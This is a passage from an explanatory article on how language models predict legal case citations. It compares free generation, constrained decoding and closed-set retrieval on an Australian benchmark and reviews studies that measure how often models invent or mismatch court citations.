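| Soccer gloves | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Used soccer shoes | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36 |

The customer will probably get gloves, even though the model gave the used shoes more than five times the probability of the gloves. The same mistake is easy to make with case law because a government minister or a large council may be a party to hundreds of cases. If the model starts to write the name of a case that isn't in the collection, it has to finish with the name of another case that begins with the same party.

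Ye and colleagues correct the distortion by sampling repeatedly and accepting each result with a probability equal to the share of probability that blocking left available while it was generated. That share is 0.1 for the gloves and 0.9 for the used shoes, which restores the original ratio.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, prove that the problem affects even a model that knows exactly how relevant every possible document is, if it doesn't know which documents are in the collection. A model trained on the fixed collection would avoid this error. The researchers also studied beam search, which keeps only the few most probable partial outputs at each step. It can find the best document but miss most of the other relevant ones, because it drops the partial outputs that lead to them early. This matters to a lawyer who wants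 all the leading cases on walk-away offers.

Commercial services have offered constrained decoding only for fairly short lists. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) reports that OpenAI's limit was 1,000 values and that Google's Gemini failed at about 120. Both numbers are far below the 18,677 citations in the Australian collection. The paper's method prepared a list of 100,000 values in 67 milliseconds and guarantees a valid output, but Xu and Bouyarmane note that accuracy still depends on the model. When Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, sorted user requests into categories without reasoning first, the constraint reduced its accuracy on one test from 72% to 63%.

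RAG doesn't restrict what the model writes, so a model that has just read *Leichhardt* may still miscopy its number or add a case from memory. It may also copy a citation from inside a retrieved judgment. That case probably exists, but the model has read only another judge's description of it. *CitaLaw*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, tests systems that attach citations separately, by retrieving statutes and cases from a fixed pool and matching them to sentences in the answer. These citations must come from the pool, but the model could still write an invented one into the sentence itself.

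When a model writes first and software looks up the citations afterward, the result depends on how strict the lookup is. A lookup that ignores the parties' names would probably accept the invented *Navitaire* citation because its number is plausible. The software also needs a rule for citations that fail. Han and colleagues had a trained model write a citation while a separate search returned five candidates. If the model's citation is among the five, the system outputs it. Otherwise, it outputs the top search result. The final answer therefore always comes from a closed set, but the system replaces every failed citation with a real case, whether or not that case fits.

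### Where the correct answers are lost

A closed-set search followed by a re-ranker gives the correct answer only if three things happen. The collection must contain the right case, the search must put it on the short list, and the re-ranker must choose it. The probabilities multiply:

P(correct) = coverage × P(retrieved, given covered) × P(chosen, given retrieved)

The best system in Han and colleagues' 2025 preprint included the right case among its five candidates for 60.4% of passages and gave it as the final answer for 52.1%. The re-ranker therefore chose correctly in 52.1 ÷ 60.4, or about 86%, of the passages where the right case was among the candidates. Coverage was 100% because Han and colleagues used only citations to cases in their database.

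Real research tools have gaps in their collections. The Good–Turing estimate for this benchmark suggested that about 18% of new citations would be to cases outside it, leaving coverage of 82%. If the other two rates stay the same, the result is 0.82 × 0.604 × 0.863, or about 43%.

| What happens, per 100 passages | Coverage 100% | Coverage 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Right case missing from the collection | 0 | 18.0 |
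| In the collection but not retrieved | 39.6 | 32.5 |
| Retrieved but not chosen | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Correct | 52.1 | 42.7 |

With full coverage, the search causes more than four-fifths of the errors. A perfect re-ranker would raise accuracy only to 60.4%. A search that found the right case 80% of the time would raise accuracy to 69% with the same re-ranker, assuming the newly found cases were no harder to choose.

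The 43% figure depends on a similar assumption. The cases missing from a collection are probably cited less often than those in it, and Han and colleagues' systems did worse on rarely cited cases. If the missing cases are mostly difficult ones, the remaining cases are easier on average, so the true result might be above 43%. It could be lower for a tool whose users ask mainly about recent decisions.

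### Why real citations can still be wrong

If we remove *Leichhardt* from the collection of five, the system still answers, returning *Herning* and *Townsend*. Both are real and on the right subject, but the answer doesn't show that the case supporting the opposite conclusion is missing.

A search can also miss a case that the collection contains. BM25 misses it when the passage and the entry use different words. Kim and colleagues point out that embeddings lose details when they compress a long judgment into one list of numbers. The length of that list also limits which cases a search can return together. If each embedding had only two numbers, cosine similarity would compare only their directions, so five cases would be five points on a circle. The two closest to any query would always be neighbors, so a search for the top two could return only 5 of the 10 possible pairs. In *On the Theoretical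 Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show that, in general, the number of values in an embedding limits the possible top-*k* lists. They also built a test with very simple queries, and even the best embedding models failed it. Their result applies to systems that give each text a single embedding.

If the re-ranker wrongly rejects a case that the search found, the error does less harm when the user can see all the candidates. A lawyer who reads five summaries can choose *Leichhardt* herself, but she can't do that if the program simply inserts one citation into a draft.

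Misgrounded citations have two causes. The system may pick the wrong case for a sentence, as when it offers *Herning* for the proposition that a walk-away offer can be a genuine compromise. In RAG, the model may also misdescribe a relevant case. It could retrieve *Leichhardt* and then state that every walk-away offer is a genuine compromise, which goes further than the court did.

Overruled cases remain in most collections because they are still real judgments, and lawyers sometimes need to read them. The text of a judgment doesn't show how later courts treated it, so lawyers use a citator, a service that records that treatment. Gao, in *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*, describes an attempt by the Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, to build a free citator with language models. Traditionally, lawyers build citators by reading thousands of new decisions a day.

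The project used a sample of about 1,000 US Supreme Court opinions, 149 of them known to have been overruled. For each one, a model read the six sentences before and after the citation in a later opinion and judged whether the later opinion overruled it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was the only one to detect more than 90% of the overruled cases. Only Mistral Large exceeded 80% precision (the share of a model's warnings that are correct), so at least one in five of Claude's warnings was false. The test covered only the Supreme Court overruling itself, and newer models may do better.

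A system with reliable citator data could remove overruled cases from its permitted list. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes the same technique for recommendation systems, where the prefix tree can leave out items that are too old. In law, this would sometimes remove too much, because a later court may reject a case on one point and leave it sound on another.

### The forced answer and the option to abstain

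A program that always returns the top-ranked case will return one even when none is relevant. If a lawyer searches the five cases for an authority on tree roots, every BM25 score is zero, but a program that sorts the scores and prints the top entry will still name a case. An embedding search will also find one case slightly closer than the rest. Constrained decoding has the same problem, because the tree of permitted citations blocks "I don't know" along with every invented citation. In all these designs, the developer has to add the option of giving no answer.

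One remedy, described in *Towards Trustworthy Reranking* (2024), is to compute a confidence value from the re-ranker's relevance scores and abstain from returning a ranking unless that value exceeds a set minimum. This method does not require access to the re-ranker's internals. With constrained decoding, a developer can instead add an entry such as "no suitable case" to the tree, though the model then has to learn when to choose it.

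Some correct answers also fall below the threshold. Suppose a system answers 1,000 passages and gets 521 right, as in the best Australian result. For illustration, suppose also that a threshold stops 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without threshold | 521 | 479 | 0 | 52% |
| With threshold | 443 | 192 | 365 | 70% |

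The answers become more reliable, but accuracy@1 falls from 52% to 44%. The system loses 78 right answers and avoids 287 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the benefit of a right one, which seems very likely for a document that a lawyer will file in court.

Choosing the threshold is difficult because scores measure similarity, which is only a rough guide to correctness. In the example with five cases, a minimum BM25 score of 3 would accept *Herning*, the wrong answer, and reject *Leichhardt*. BM25 scores also tend to rise with the number of words in the query, so a threshold that suits short questions will be too low for long passages. To see how often the system responds when it should not, a developer needs test questions that have no answer in the collection, and the Australian benchmark has none.

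### Is a wrong real case harder to notice?

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, argue that citing a real case for something it does not support may be more dangerous than inventing a case, because the error is "subtler and more difficult to spot". They criticize the research company LexisNexis for advertising "hallucination-free" linked citations, because a link shows only that the document exists. *Herning* would pass a lookup that exposes an invented case, and a working link may even discourage a lawyer from reading the judgment. Software does not yet solve this problem. Liu and colleagues tested five models as citation checkers, and all five struggled with the subtler kinds of error.

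A reader can at least open and read a real case. Linklaters makes this point in favor of RAG, which can link an answer to its sources so that readers can verify its conclusions. Readers could not check *Varghese* this way because its only text came from ChatGPT.

Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on how the lawyer checks citations. A lawyer who reads every case before citing it will catch both kinds of error, and a closed-set system saves her from searching for cases that don't exist. A lawyer who checks only that each case exists will still file the misgrounded citations. If a new tool replaced ten invented citations in his draft with ten irrelevant real ones, the document he filed would be worse. The trade need not be that bad, because the collection will contain the right case for some questions where a free-writing model would have invented one. A wrong real case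 can also help a careful reader find the right one. The court decided *Herning* a year after *Leichhardt* on the same question, so a lawyer who opens *Herning* may well find *Leichhardt* discussed there.

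## Both settings tested on the same Australian passages

The AusLaw Citation Benchmark comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two settings. Han, Burgess and Shareghi gave the same 1,000 passages to models that wrote citations freely and to systems that searched a fixed collection. General-purpose models from 2024 got almost none right when writing freely. A small model that the researchers trained for the task got 51.7% right, also writing freely, and their best system that used search got 52.1%. The difference is four passages, well within the range of chance. The researchers did not count how many wrong answers were fabricated, so the two settings can be compared on accuracy but not on kinds of error.

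The work has appeared in three versions. Shareghi, Han and Burgess (2024), in *Methods for Legal Citation Prediction in the Age of LLMs*, tested prompting, training and search. A revised preprint in May 2025 added trained re-rankers, one of which produced the 52.1%. In the 2026 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, Han and colleagues add that BM25, which scores shared words, finds the right case more often than embeddings do. The 2024 preprint had tested only embeddings. They also put the remaining gap at about 40%, which implies a best accuracy near 60%, compared with 52.1% in the revised preprint. The detailed results below come from the preprints, and all the models in them date from 2024.

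### How the researchers built the test

The judgments come from the New South Wales section of the Open Australian Legal Corpus, a public collection of legal texts. For each of the 82,530 citations between cases in that section, Shareghi and colleagues gave a language model the two-sentence passage and the name and full text of the cited case, and asked it why the judge had cited the case. They call the answer the "reason of cite". For about a third of the citations, the model's answer gave no clear reason, so the researchers dropped them. They set aside 1,000 of the remaining 55,005 for testing and used the rest for training.

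This selection makes the test easier than real drafting because every remaining passage contains some hint of why the judge cited the case. It also leaves out important authorities. NSW Caselaw, the official site for these judgments, lists decisions of the state's own courts, such as the Supreme Court, the District Court and the Land and Environment Court. High Court of Australia decisions bind all of these courts but appear to fall outside the collection, so no test passage has one as its answer.

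The passages also contain clues that a lawyer looking for a case wouldn't have. The software blanks out the name of the cited case but leaves the text around it. One sample passage keeps a pinpoint to paragraph 7, the name of the judge who wrote it and the names of the two judges who agreed. Another keeps the full citation of a second case on the same point. Because the software looks for the exact name, a shortened form such as *Green* in the preceding sentence would probably remain too. *LegalPincite* (2026), a dataset of judgments from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is stricter and removes citation information from its queries. It is designed to avoid limitations that inflate performance on earlier datasets.

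### Writing the citation from memory

In the open-world tests, Shareghi and colleagues gave the models the passage and asked for up to five citations. All the general-purpose models scored close to zero. The researchers then made the task easier by adding the model-written reason to the prompt. They call this leaking, because another model had written the reason with access to the correct case. The table shows the results with the leaked reason, followed by those of two models that the researchers trained for the task and gave only the passage.

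| Model | What it read | Accuracy@1 | Accuracy@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Passage and reason | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Passage and reason | 15.5% | 16.8% |
| Command R+ | Passage and reason | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | Passage and reason | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| SaulLM-7B (legal model) | Passage and reason | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SaulLM-54B (legal model) | Passage and reason | 2.0% | 2.7% |
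| Cite-LLaMA-3.1-8B (trained for the task) | Passage only | 46.2% | one answer only |
| Cite-SaulLM-7B (trained for the task) | Passage only | 51.7% | one answer only |

Claude's four extra guesses raised its score by only 1.3 points. When its first citation was wrong, the other four almost never included the right one. A list of five citations from a search is much more useful, as the closed-set results below show.

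The researchers treat the scores with the leaked reason as an upper limit on what these models can do, but the leaked reason may not help much. In their sample, the reason is that the judge cited the case for the standard of proof on likely injury under the Trees Act, which is already clear from the passage. This adds little for a model that can't already match that standard to the case that set it.

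The prompt code printed in the preprint replaces the entire leaked reason with a placeholder, when it was presumably meant to replace only the case name. If the researchers ran it that way, the models never received the reason. The printed code is probably a misprint, because Claude's 15.5% is well above the near-zero scores that the researchers report for the passage alone.

GPT-4o's single correct answer in 1,000 is also hard to interpret because the researchers do not explain how they matched answers to the correct citation. A model that named *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Green* correctly but cited a printed report instead of [2004] NSWCA 341 may have scored zero. Some of the failures could therefore be differences of format. Format is unlikely to explain all of them, since newer models also struggle to recall exact American citations in *LegalCiteBench*, which covers 21 models.

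### Training a small model on the task

The two models at the bottom of the table started as LLaMA-3.1-8B, a general model from Meta, and SaulLM-7B, a model built for legal text. Shareghi and colleagues trained each on about 54,000 passages with the case name blanked out, teaching it to write the reason and then the citation. Training made ten passes through the data. It needed only one graphics processor because it adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged. LLaMA-3.1-8B then scored 46.2% from the passage alone, while the LLaMA model with almost nine times as many parameters, which did not get this training, scored 1.6% with the leaked reason.

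This is strong evidence that a model can write real citations from memory. It also fits the explanation that models fabricate citations because they fail to retain arbitrary facts, since ten passes through the data give a model many chances to associate a case name with its number. The training also taught the models the expected citation format and which cases tend to be answers. The trained model therefore has something like a closed set in its memory, although nothing forces it to stay within that set. The sample code that Shareghi, Han and Burgess released with Cite-SaulLM-7B has no list of permitted cases. The model generates text, and the code cuts it off after the citation.

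SaulLM's score is harder to judge because its developers had pretrained it on the Open Australian Legal Corpus, including the New South Wales judgments. Its pretraining data therefore probably included the test passages with their citations in place. This exposure was clearly not enough on its own, since the SaulLM models scored 2% or less without further training. After that training, SaulLM led LLaMA by 5.5 points. The researchers credit the lead to SaulLM's legal specialization, but the earlier exposure may account for some of it. LLaMA's pretraining data may have included the same judgments, because they are on public websites.

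### Searching the collection

For the closed-set tests, the researchers indexed the 18,677 cases in three ways, using each case's full judgment, its catchwords (the short phrases at the top of a judgment that show its subject) or the collected reasons why judges had cited it. They searched each index with two kinds of embedding, a general one from OpenAI and a much smaller one trained on Australian law, using only the passage as the query.

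| Text in the index | OpenAI embedding: first answer / first five | Australian embedding: first answer / first five |
|---|---|---|
| Full judgment | 14.9% / 32.0% | 8.7% / 20.7% |
| Catchwords | 14.7% / 32.5% | 10.5% / 22.4% |
| Collected reasons | 27.1% / 53.8% | 29.5% / 54.5% |

The choice of text mattered more than the choice of embedding. A judgment may run to hundreds of paragraphs on several issues, but later judges often cite it for only one issue. The collected reasons describe the case as later judges use it, which is closer to what the passage is about. The researchers see a general advantage for the Australian embedding, but the table shows an advantage only for the collected reasons.

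In every row, the right case was among the first five about twice as often as it was first. Shareghi and colleagues tried several ways to close this gap. The first was query expansion, in which a model reads the passage, guesses why the judge would cite a case there, and adds the guess to the query. With the collected reasons and OpenAI's embedding, guesses from GPT-4o raised accuracy@1 from 27.1% to 29.6%, and guesses from Cite-SaulLM-7B raised it to 35.1%. Cite-SaulLM-7B may have done better partly because it had been trained to imitate the reasons in the index. With full judgments in the index, GPT-4o's guesses lowered accuracy@1 from 14.9% to 14.3%, and Cite-SaulLM-7B's raised it only to 17.4%.

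The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rank the first five search results. It put the right case first for 42.2% of passages when the candidates came from the collected reasons and 21.7% when they came from the catchwords. These results are the closest we have to a comparison of one model in both settings. Out of 1,000 passages, GPT-4o found the right case for 1 when it wrote freely with a hint, and for 217 (catchwords) or 422 (reasons) when it chose from a list of real cases. Much of the improvement came from the search, whose top result was already right for 147 and 271 passages respectively.

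The 2025 revision replaced GPT-4o with re-rankers trained on the benchmark in several ways. In one, the model received a single reason for each candidate and learned to output only the citation. In others, it received a summary of all the reasons, or the reason that best matched the query, and learned to write an explanation before the citation. The researchers produced some of these explanations by giving a language model the correct answer and instructing it to explain the choice without revealing that it had been given the answer.

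The instructions for that step also include a warning that the right case may be missing from the five candidates. The training target was still the right case when this happened, so the re-ranker learned to sometimes name a case not on its list. Some of the 52.1% may therefore come from memory. If so, the re-ranker's rate of choosing correctly from its list was lower than the 86% calculated earlier.

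### When the search overrules the model

The voting method was meant to combine the trained model's accuracy with the safety of a fixed collection. The software adds the model's written reason to the query, then runs the search. It keeps the model's citation if that citation is among the first five results and otherwise returns the top result.

| Trained model | Model alone | Voting, OpenAI embedding | Voting, Australian embedding |
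|---|---|---|---|
| Cite-SaulLM-7B | 51.7% | 48.2% | 45.3% |
| Cite-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 46.2% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

Shareghi and colleagues call voting the best of their hybrid methods, and it did do better than query expansion and GPT-4o's ranking. But voting made the trained models less accurate in three of the four pairings. The one improvement was 11 passages in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

With Cite-SaulLM-7B and OpenAI's embedding, the model alone was right on 517 passages and the vote was right on 482, a net loss of 35. Voting makes a right answer wrong when the search leaves the right case out of its five results, because the system then returns another case. It corrects a wrong answer when the model's citation is not among the five and the right case is ranked first. The net loss is unsurprising because the system let the search override the model, and the search alone was less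 accurate, putting the right case first for only 35.1% of passages.

The rule is also stricter than necessary, because it rejects any citation outside the first five results, even one to a real case that the search ranked sixth. The software could instead look up the model's citation in the full list of 18,677 and replace it only if it is absent. Every right answer in this benchmark is on that list, so an absent citation must be wrong and replacing it can't lower the score. Cite-SaulLM-7B would still score at least 51.7%, and the system could never return a fabricated citation. The preprints do not report this test.

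In a real research tool, the simpler rule would replace a good citation with a worse one if, for example, the model correctly cited a High Court decision but the collection held only state judgments. A developer could reduce this problem by checking citations against a much larger list of real cases than the one the tool searches.

Constrained decoding could also isolate the effect of restricting citations to the collection. The same trained model would answer every passage twice, once freely and once with all citations outside the collection blocked, so any difference in accuracy would come from the restriction. In the published comparison, the open and closed systems also differ in their training, their inputs and the number of models involved.

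### Accuracy on rare and familiar cases

Shareghi and colleagues broke down the results of Cite-LLaMA-3.1-8B by how often each case appears in the benchmark. The model was right every time on cases with more than 100 citations, but less than 40% of the time on cases with 20 or fewer. The researchers call this a negative correlation between accuracy and citation frequency, but their figures show a positive one.

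The overall score of 46.2% therefore depends heavily on familiar cases. Accuracy was below 40% on cases with 20 or fewer citations, so even if it was 100% on the others, at least a tenth of the test passages must have had answers with more than 20 citations. The lower figure is a better guide for experienced lawyers, who probably already know the most famous cases in their field and need help with the obscure ones.

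About 18% of all the passages cite a case that appears only once in the benchmark, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 180 of them. If such a passage is in the test set, its case was never a correct answer in the model's training, and the model has to rely on something from its pretraining data to answer.

A search can in principle find a case that nobody has cited before, if the index contains the judgment. This could be the strongest practical argument for a closed set. But the preprints break down results by citation frequency only for Cite-LLaMA-3.1-8B, so we don't know whether the searches did better on rare cases. The journal abstract describes rarely cited cases as a persistent difficulty without separating the two settings.

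### Test answers in the search index

A more serious problem is that the index of collected reasons very probably contains reasons written from the test passages themselves. Shareghi and colleagues define a case's entry as all the reasons for which judges cited it, and they do not mention leaving out the test set. They also describe the closed-world setting as covering all 18,677 cases. If the only passage citing a case were in the test set, leaving out the reason from that passage would give the case no entry, and the search could never find it.

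For the passage about compromise and capitulation, the model-written reason might be that the judge cited *Leichhardt* for the difference between a genuine offer and a demand to capitulate. A search would then compare the passage with a paraphrase of itself. The effect is small if the case's entry contains 100 reasons, but if it contains only one, the paraphrase is the whole entry. A lawyer writing a new document would get no such help, because no entry would contain a reason based on her sentence.

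If the researchers had left the test reasons out of the index, about 18% of the passages would have had no right answer in it, in line with the Good–Turing estimate. The published results therefore show how a search performs when the index has a right answer for every passage and each entry already includes the test passage's own reason, neither of which would be true for a new judgment.

The catchword and full-judgment indexes don't have this flaw, because the court wrote that text before the later judge cited the case, but their scores are much lower. With catchwords, the search alone was right 14.7% of the time and GPT-4o's ranking 21.7%. Those figures probably underestimate a well-built tool, which could fairly use reasons from earlier judgments. A reason index built this way would most likely score between the catchword results and the published ones. Either way, GPT-4o did far better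 with real candidates than from memory, but the tie between the trained model and the best search system may depend on the flawed index.

The journal version's BM25 result should be read with the same caution. A paraphrase of a passage is likely to keep its unusual words, which BM25 weights heavily. If the journal version used the same index, some of BM25's lead over embeddings could come from the test reasons. BM25 could also have a real advantage, because judges often quote the cases they cite and use the same statutory terms. An experiment without the test reasons could distinguish these explanations.

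The researchers also do not say that they kept passages from the same judgment together when dividing them into training and test sets. A judge who discusses *Leichhardt* in two consecutive paragraphs might supply one passage to the training set and a very similar one to the test set. Such overlap would help both the trained models and the search. Shareghi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the methods on passages from outside the benchmark's distribution. Testing on judgments from a later year would avoid this overlap and show how the systems perform on cases decided after the training data ended.

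The search also compares each passage with every entry regardless of date, so for a judgment from 2004 it may return *Herning*, a 2005 decision that the judge could not have cited. Filtering out later decisions would be easy and should raise accuracy a little.

### How reliable the model-written reasons are

Almost every system in the comparison depends on the model-written reasons. The open-world prompts include them as hints, the small models are trained on them, the best index uses them as entries, and the re-rankers read them as descriptions of the candidates. The preprints do not report that lawyers checked these reasons.

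A similar dataset suggests that such a check would find problems. For *SG-LegalCite*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, extract the legal principle behind each citation in 8,523 Singapore judgments. Researchers leave this work to models because a human expert would need an estimated four to five hours per judgment. Three legal experts rated 131 of the extracted principles at an average of 3.22 out of 5. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, averaged 3.65 for principles it extracted from the same judgments. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, and Lee and colleagues point out that one citation can support several reasonable statements of the principle. The ratings don't transfer directly to the Australian reasons, but they show that a model can describe a point imperfectly even when it is given the passage.

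The sample record that attributes a remark about tree roots to *Leichhardt* contains a worse kind of error, because the citation itself is wrong. *Leichhardt* dates from 2004, apparently two years before the Trees Act, and is about costs. The model that wrote the reason had the full text of the case, but still wrote that the judge cited it for the standard of proof under the Trees Act. The model's instructions prohibited speculation but didn't require it to check whether the case matched the passage.

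If the bad record is in the data, the entry for *Leichhardt* combines settlement offers with tree roots, which makes it a slightly worse match for both subjects. The error may be only in the printed example, if the researchers changed the case name for illustration. A simple program could look for similar errors by flagging any passage in which a case is older than a statute it supposedly interprets.

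Bad records and vague reasons probably lower the scores, while having the test reasons in the index raises them. The preprints don't include enough information to estimate either effect, so small differences between systems mean little. With 1,000 passages, sampling alone gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about three percentage points.

### The wrong answers nobody sorted

Each of Cite-SaulLM-7B's 483 wrong answers could be a real case that the judge didn't cite, a mismatched citation or an invented one. Shareghi and colleagues score all three as zero, and neither preprint reports how many there were of each. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how many fabricated citations a closed set would have prevented.

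The researchers call citations outside their collection "hallucinations". They did not count them, and such a count would be a poor measure of fabrication. A citation to a real High Court decision would count as a hallucination because the collection has only New South Wales cases. A mismatched citation could also be hard to classify, because its number may be in the collection under a different name.

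The closed-set errors also need sorting, because a defensible answer such as *Herning* scores zero, just as an irrelevant medical case does. The share of answers a lawyer would accept must therefore be higher than accuracy@1 in both settings, and the gap could differ between them.

Anyone could now do much of this work, because the researchers have released their code, data and models. They could first run Cite-SaulLM-7B on the 1,000 test passages, then look up each wrong citation by name and number in a broad database of Australian judgments to separate the fabricated and mismatched citations from the real ones. Lawyers could then read the remaining wrong cases from both settings, without knowing which system produced them, and judge whether each one supports its passage.

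## Models asked for cases from memory

The Australian experiments recorded how often a model named the case that the judge had cited, but not how often it made one up. Liu and colleagues counted invented citations in American court documents drafted by ChatGPT models. The rate fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with an August 2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Two other American studies report much higher rates of apparently the same failure, 58% to 88% in one and mostly above 94% in the other. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted as an error. All the models asked for cases date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the three experiments tested the same model with and without web search.

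### Questions about random federal cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, put more than 800,000 queries to four models that are now outdated: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They drew 5,000 real cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and asked 14 kinds of question about them. They could check answers to nine kinds against existing records. The other five, which included stating a case's central holding, had no such records, so they asked those questions twice, with some randomness in the output, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. This method gives only a minimum error rate, because it misses cases where both answers are wrong but consistent.

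The table shows how often GPT-4 gave a false answer to the questions closest to citation. The prompts included three sample questions with answers.

| Question about a real case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District (trial) courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
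| What is a quotation from it? | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| What is a case that it cites? | 83% | 96% | 93% |

The widely quoted range, from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, pools the questions with checkable answers, so it doesn't measure how often these models invented cases. The researchers supplied the case, and many wrong answers gave the wrong judge or outcome. Even for the last question in the table, a real case counts as a hallucination if the opinion doesn't cite it. An earlier preprint of *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) put the low end of the range at 69%, for GPT-3.5.

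The third question comes closest to measuring fabricated and mismatched citations, because the model receives a real case name and has to supply the volume and page. GPT-4 gave the wrong citation for 69% of Supreme Court cases, and PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did so for nearly all cases from the lower courts.

GPT-4's error rate on this question falls from 69% to 27% as the courts become less prominent. A likely explanation is that it declined to answer more often, because Dahl and colleagues count an abstention as a non-hallucination. It is unlikely to have recalled trial court decisions more accurately than Supreme Court ones. They describe abstentions as generally rare, but the quotation results suggest that some questions produced many. When the researchers asked for a quotation from an appeals court case without giving sample answers, GPT-4's error rate was 0.1% and GPT-3.5's was zero. With three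 sample answers in the prompt, the rates were 64% and 100%. The samples probably led the models to invent quotations where they had previously declined to answer. A low error rate in this study can therefore reflect either correct answers or abstentions.

Across all the checkable questions, the models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. The design of the test explains part of this difference. The citation in the question shows which series of reports the case is in, and one series contains only Supreme Court decisions, while a district court case could come from any of 94 courts. Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and also did well on the Second, which includes New York. They did worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, although lawyers generally consider it the most influential.

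The researchers measured prominence within the Supreme Court using PageRank, which gives a case a high score if other high-scoring cases cite it. Errors became less common as prominence rose. For every model except Llama 2, the improvement came mainly from a sharp drop above the 90th percentile. The small model trained on Australian citations was also biased toward familiar cases. Errors were least common on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and most common on the oldest and newest. The researchers balanced their sample across years, so it contains far more old cases than a modern court document would cite, which probably raised the overall error rates.

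Some questions contained a false premise. When asked about a dissent by a Supreme Court justice who had not dissented, GPT-4 answered as if the dissent existed 69% of the time, and PaLM 2 did so 99% of the time. When asked in what year the Court had overruled a case it had never overruled, GPT-4 gave a year 53% of the time. Llama 2 almost never accepted these premises, but often because it wrongly answered that the case or the justice did not exist. A lawyer can easily ask such a question by accident. Schwartz did something similar in *Mata* when he asked ChatGPT for decisions that supported his argument without knowing whether there were any.

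Dahl and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence indicates when to trust it. They had each model answer every question ten more times and measured how many of these answers agreed with the original. The average gap between this agreement and the model's accuracy was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2, and all four were overconfident. GPT-4 was right most often, but its agreement was a worse guide to its accuracy than PaLM 2's or GPT-3.5's. Repeating a question will therefore not expose every fabricated answer.

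### Citations that the model chooses

A model drafting a document can cite whichever cases it recalls best, which is probably the main reason the drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues found much lower rates. They collected real court filings that contained AI-generated false citations and worked backward to prompts that could have produced them. In one prompt, a woman wants to sue without paying the court fees, and a judge has recommended refusing her request. The prompt lists her reasons and asks for a written objection that cites relevant cases.

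The researchers gave 92 such prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database, and counted the fabricated and mismatched ones.

GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases. Half of the cases it named had been cited more than 500 times since, yet about a quarter of the citations it gave were false. The GPT-4o models named much less famous cases, with a median as low as 105 later citations, and made far fewer errors. GPT-4o also drew on the most diverse set of cases of any model tested, so a preference for obscure cases can't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse.

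The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is statistically significant (p = 0.001). Each model wrote about 1,000 citations on average, so the two rates correspond to very roughly 12 and 66 false ones. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4o because the researchers used the best of the earlier releases, and the lowest of several measured rates is usually lower than that model's true rate. This bias is unlikely to account for a fivefold difference. The results support the researchers' modest conclusion that rates are no longer falling consistently from one release to the next.

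Liu, Stammbach and Henderson limit the finding in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* to free and low-cost models, so it doesn't show that the best models available in 2025 were getting worse. They suggest that providers should make such models decline legal work beyond their ability or switch the user to a stronger model. The prompts may also be harder than ordinary drafting, because they came from filings in which AI had already produced false citations.

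Liu and colleagues do not say whether the models could search the web while drafting. If they couldn't, the 6.57% rate applies to citations written from memory, and a ChatGPT user with search switched on might see a lower one. If they could, GPT-5.1 wrote false citations even though it could look cases up, which would be more worrying for anyone who relies on search to prevent them.

A small rate per citation can be a large rate per document. The experiment produced 8 × 92 = 736 documents, or about 11 citations each. If errors were independent of one another, the chance that a document with 11 citations contains at least one false one would be:

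- at 1.23% per citation: 1 − 0.9877¹¹ ≈ 13%
- at 6.57% per citation: 1 − 0.9343¹¹ ≈ 53%

Errors probably cluster in documents on difficult subjects, which would lower both figures. But the newer models wrote more citations per document, which raises the figure for GPT-5.1.

### Recovering a court's own list of authorities

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) set a much harder task. They took 1,000 American opinions from the past decade and had language models turn each one into short questions like those a lawyer might ask. One question describes a passenger in a vehicle that police in New Jersey searched without a warrant, and asks which cases support a challenge to the search. The correct answer is the list of cases the court cited in the original opinion. A second version supplies two to four of those cases and asks for the rest.

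The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list) and recall (the share of the court's list that the model named). If the court cited 20 cases and the model names 8, of which 2 are on the list, precision is 25%, recall is 10%, and F1 is about 14%.

- Precision: 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25
- Recall: 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10
- F1: 2 × 0.25 × 0.10 ÷ (0.25 + 0.10) ≈ 0.14, or 14 out of 100

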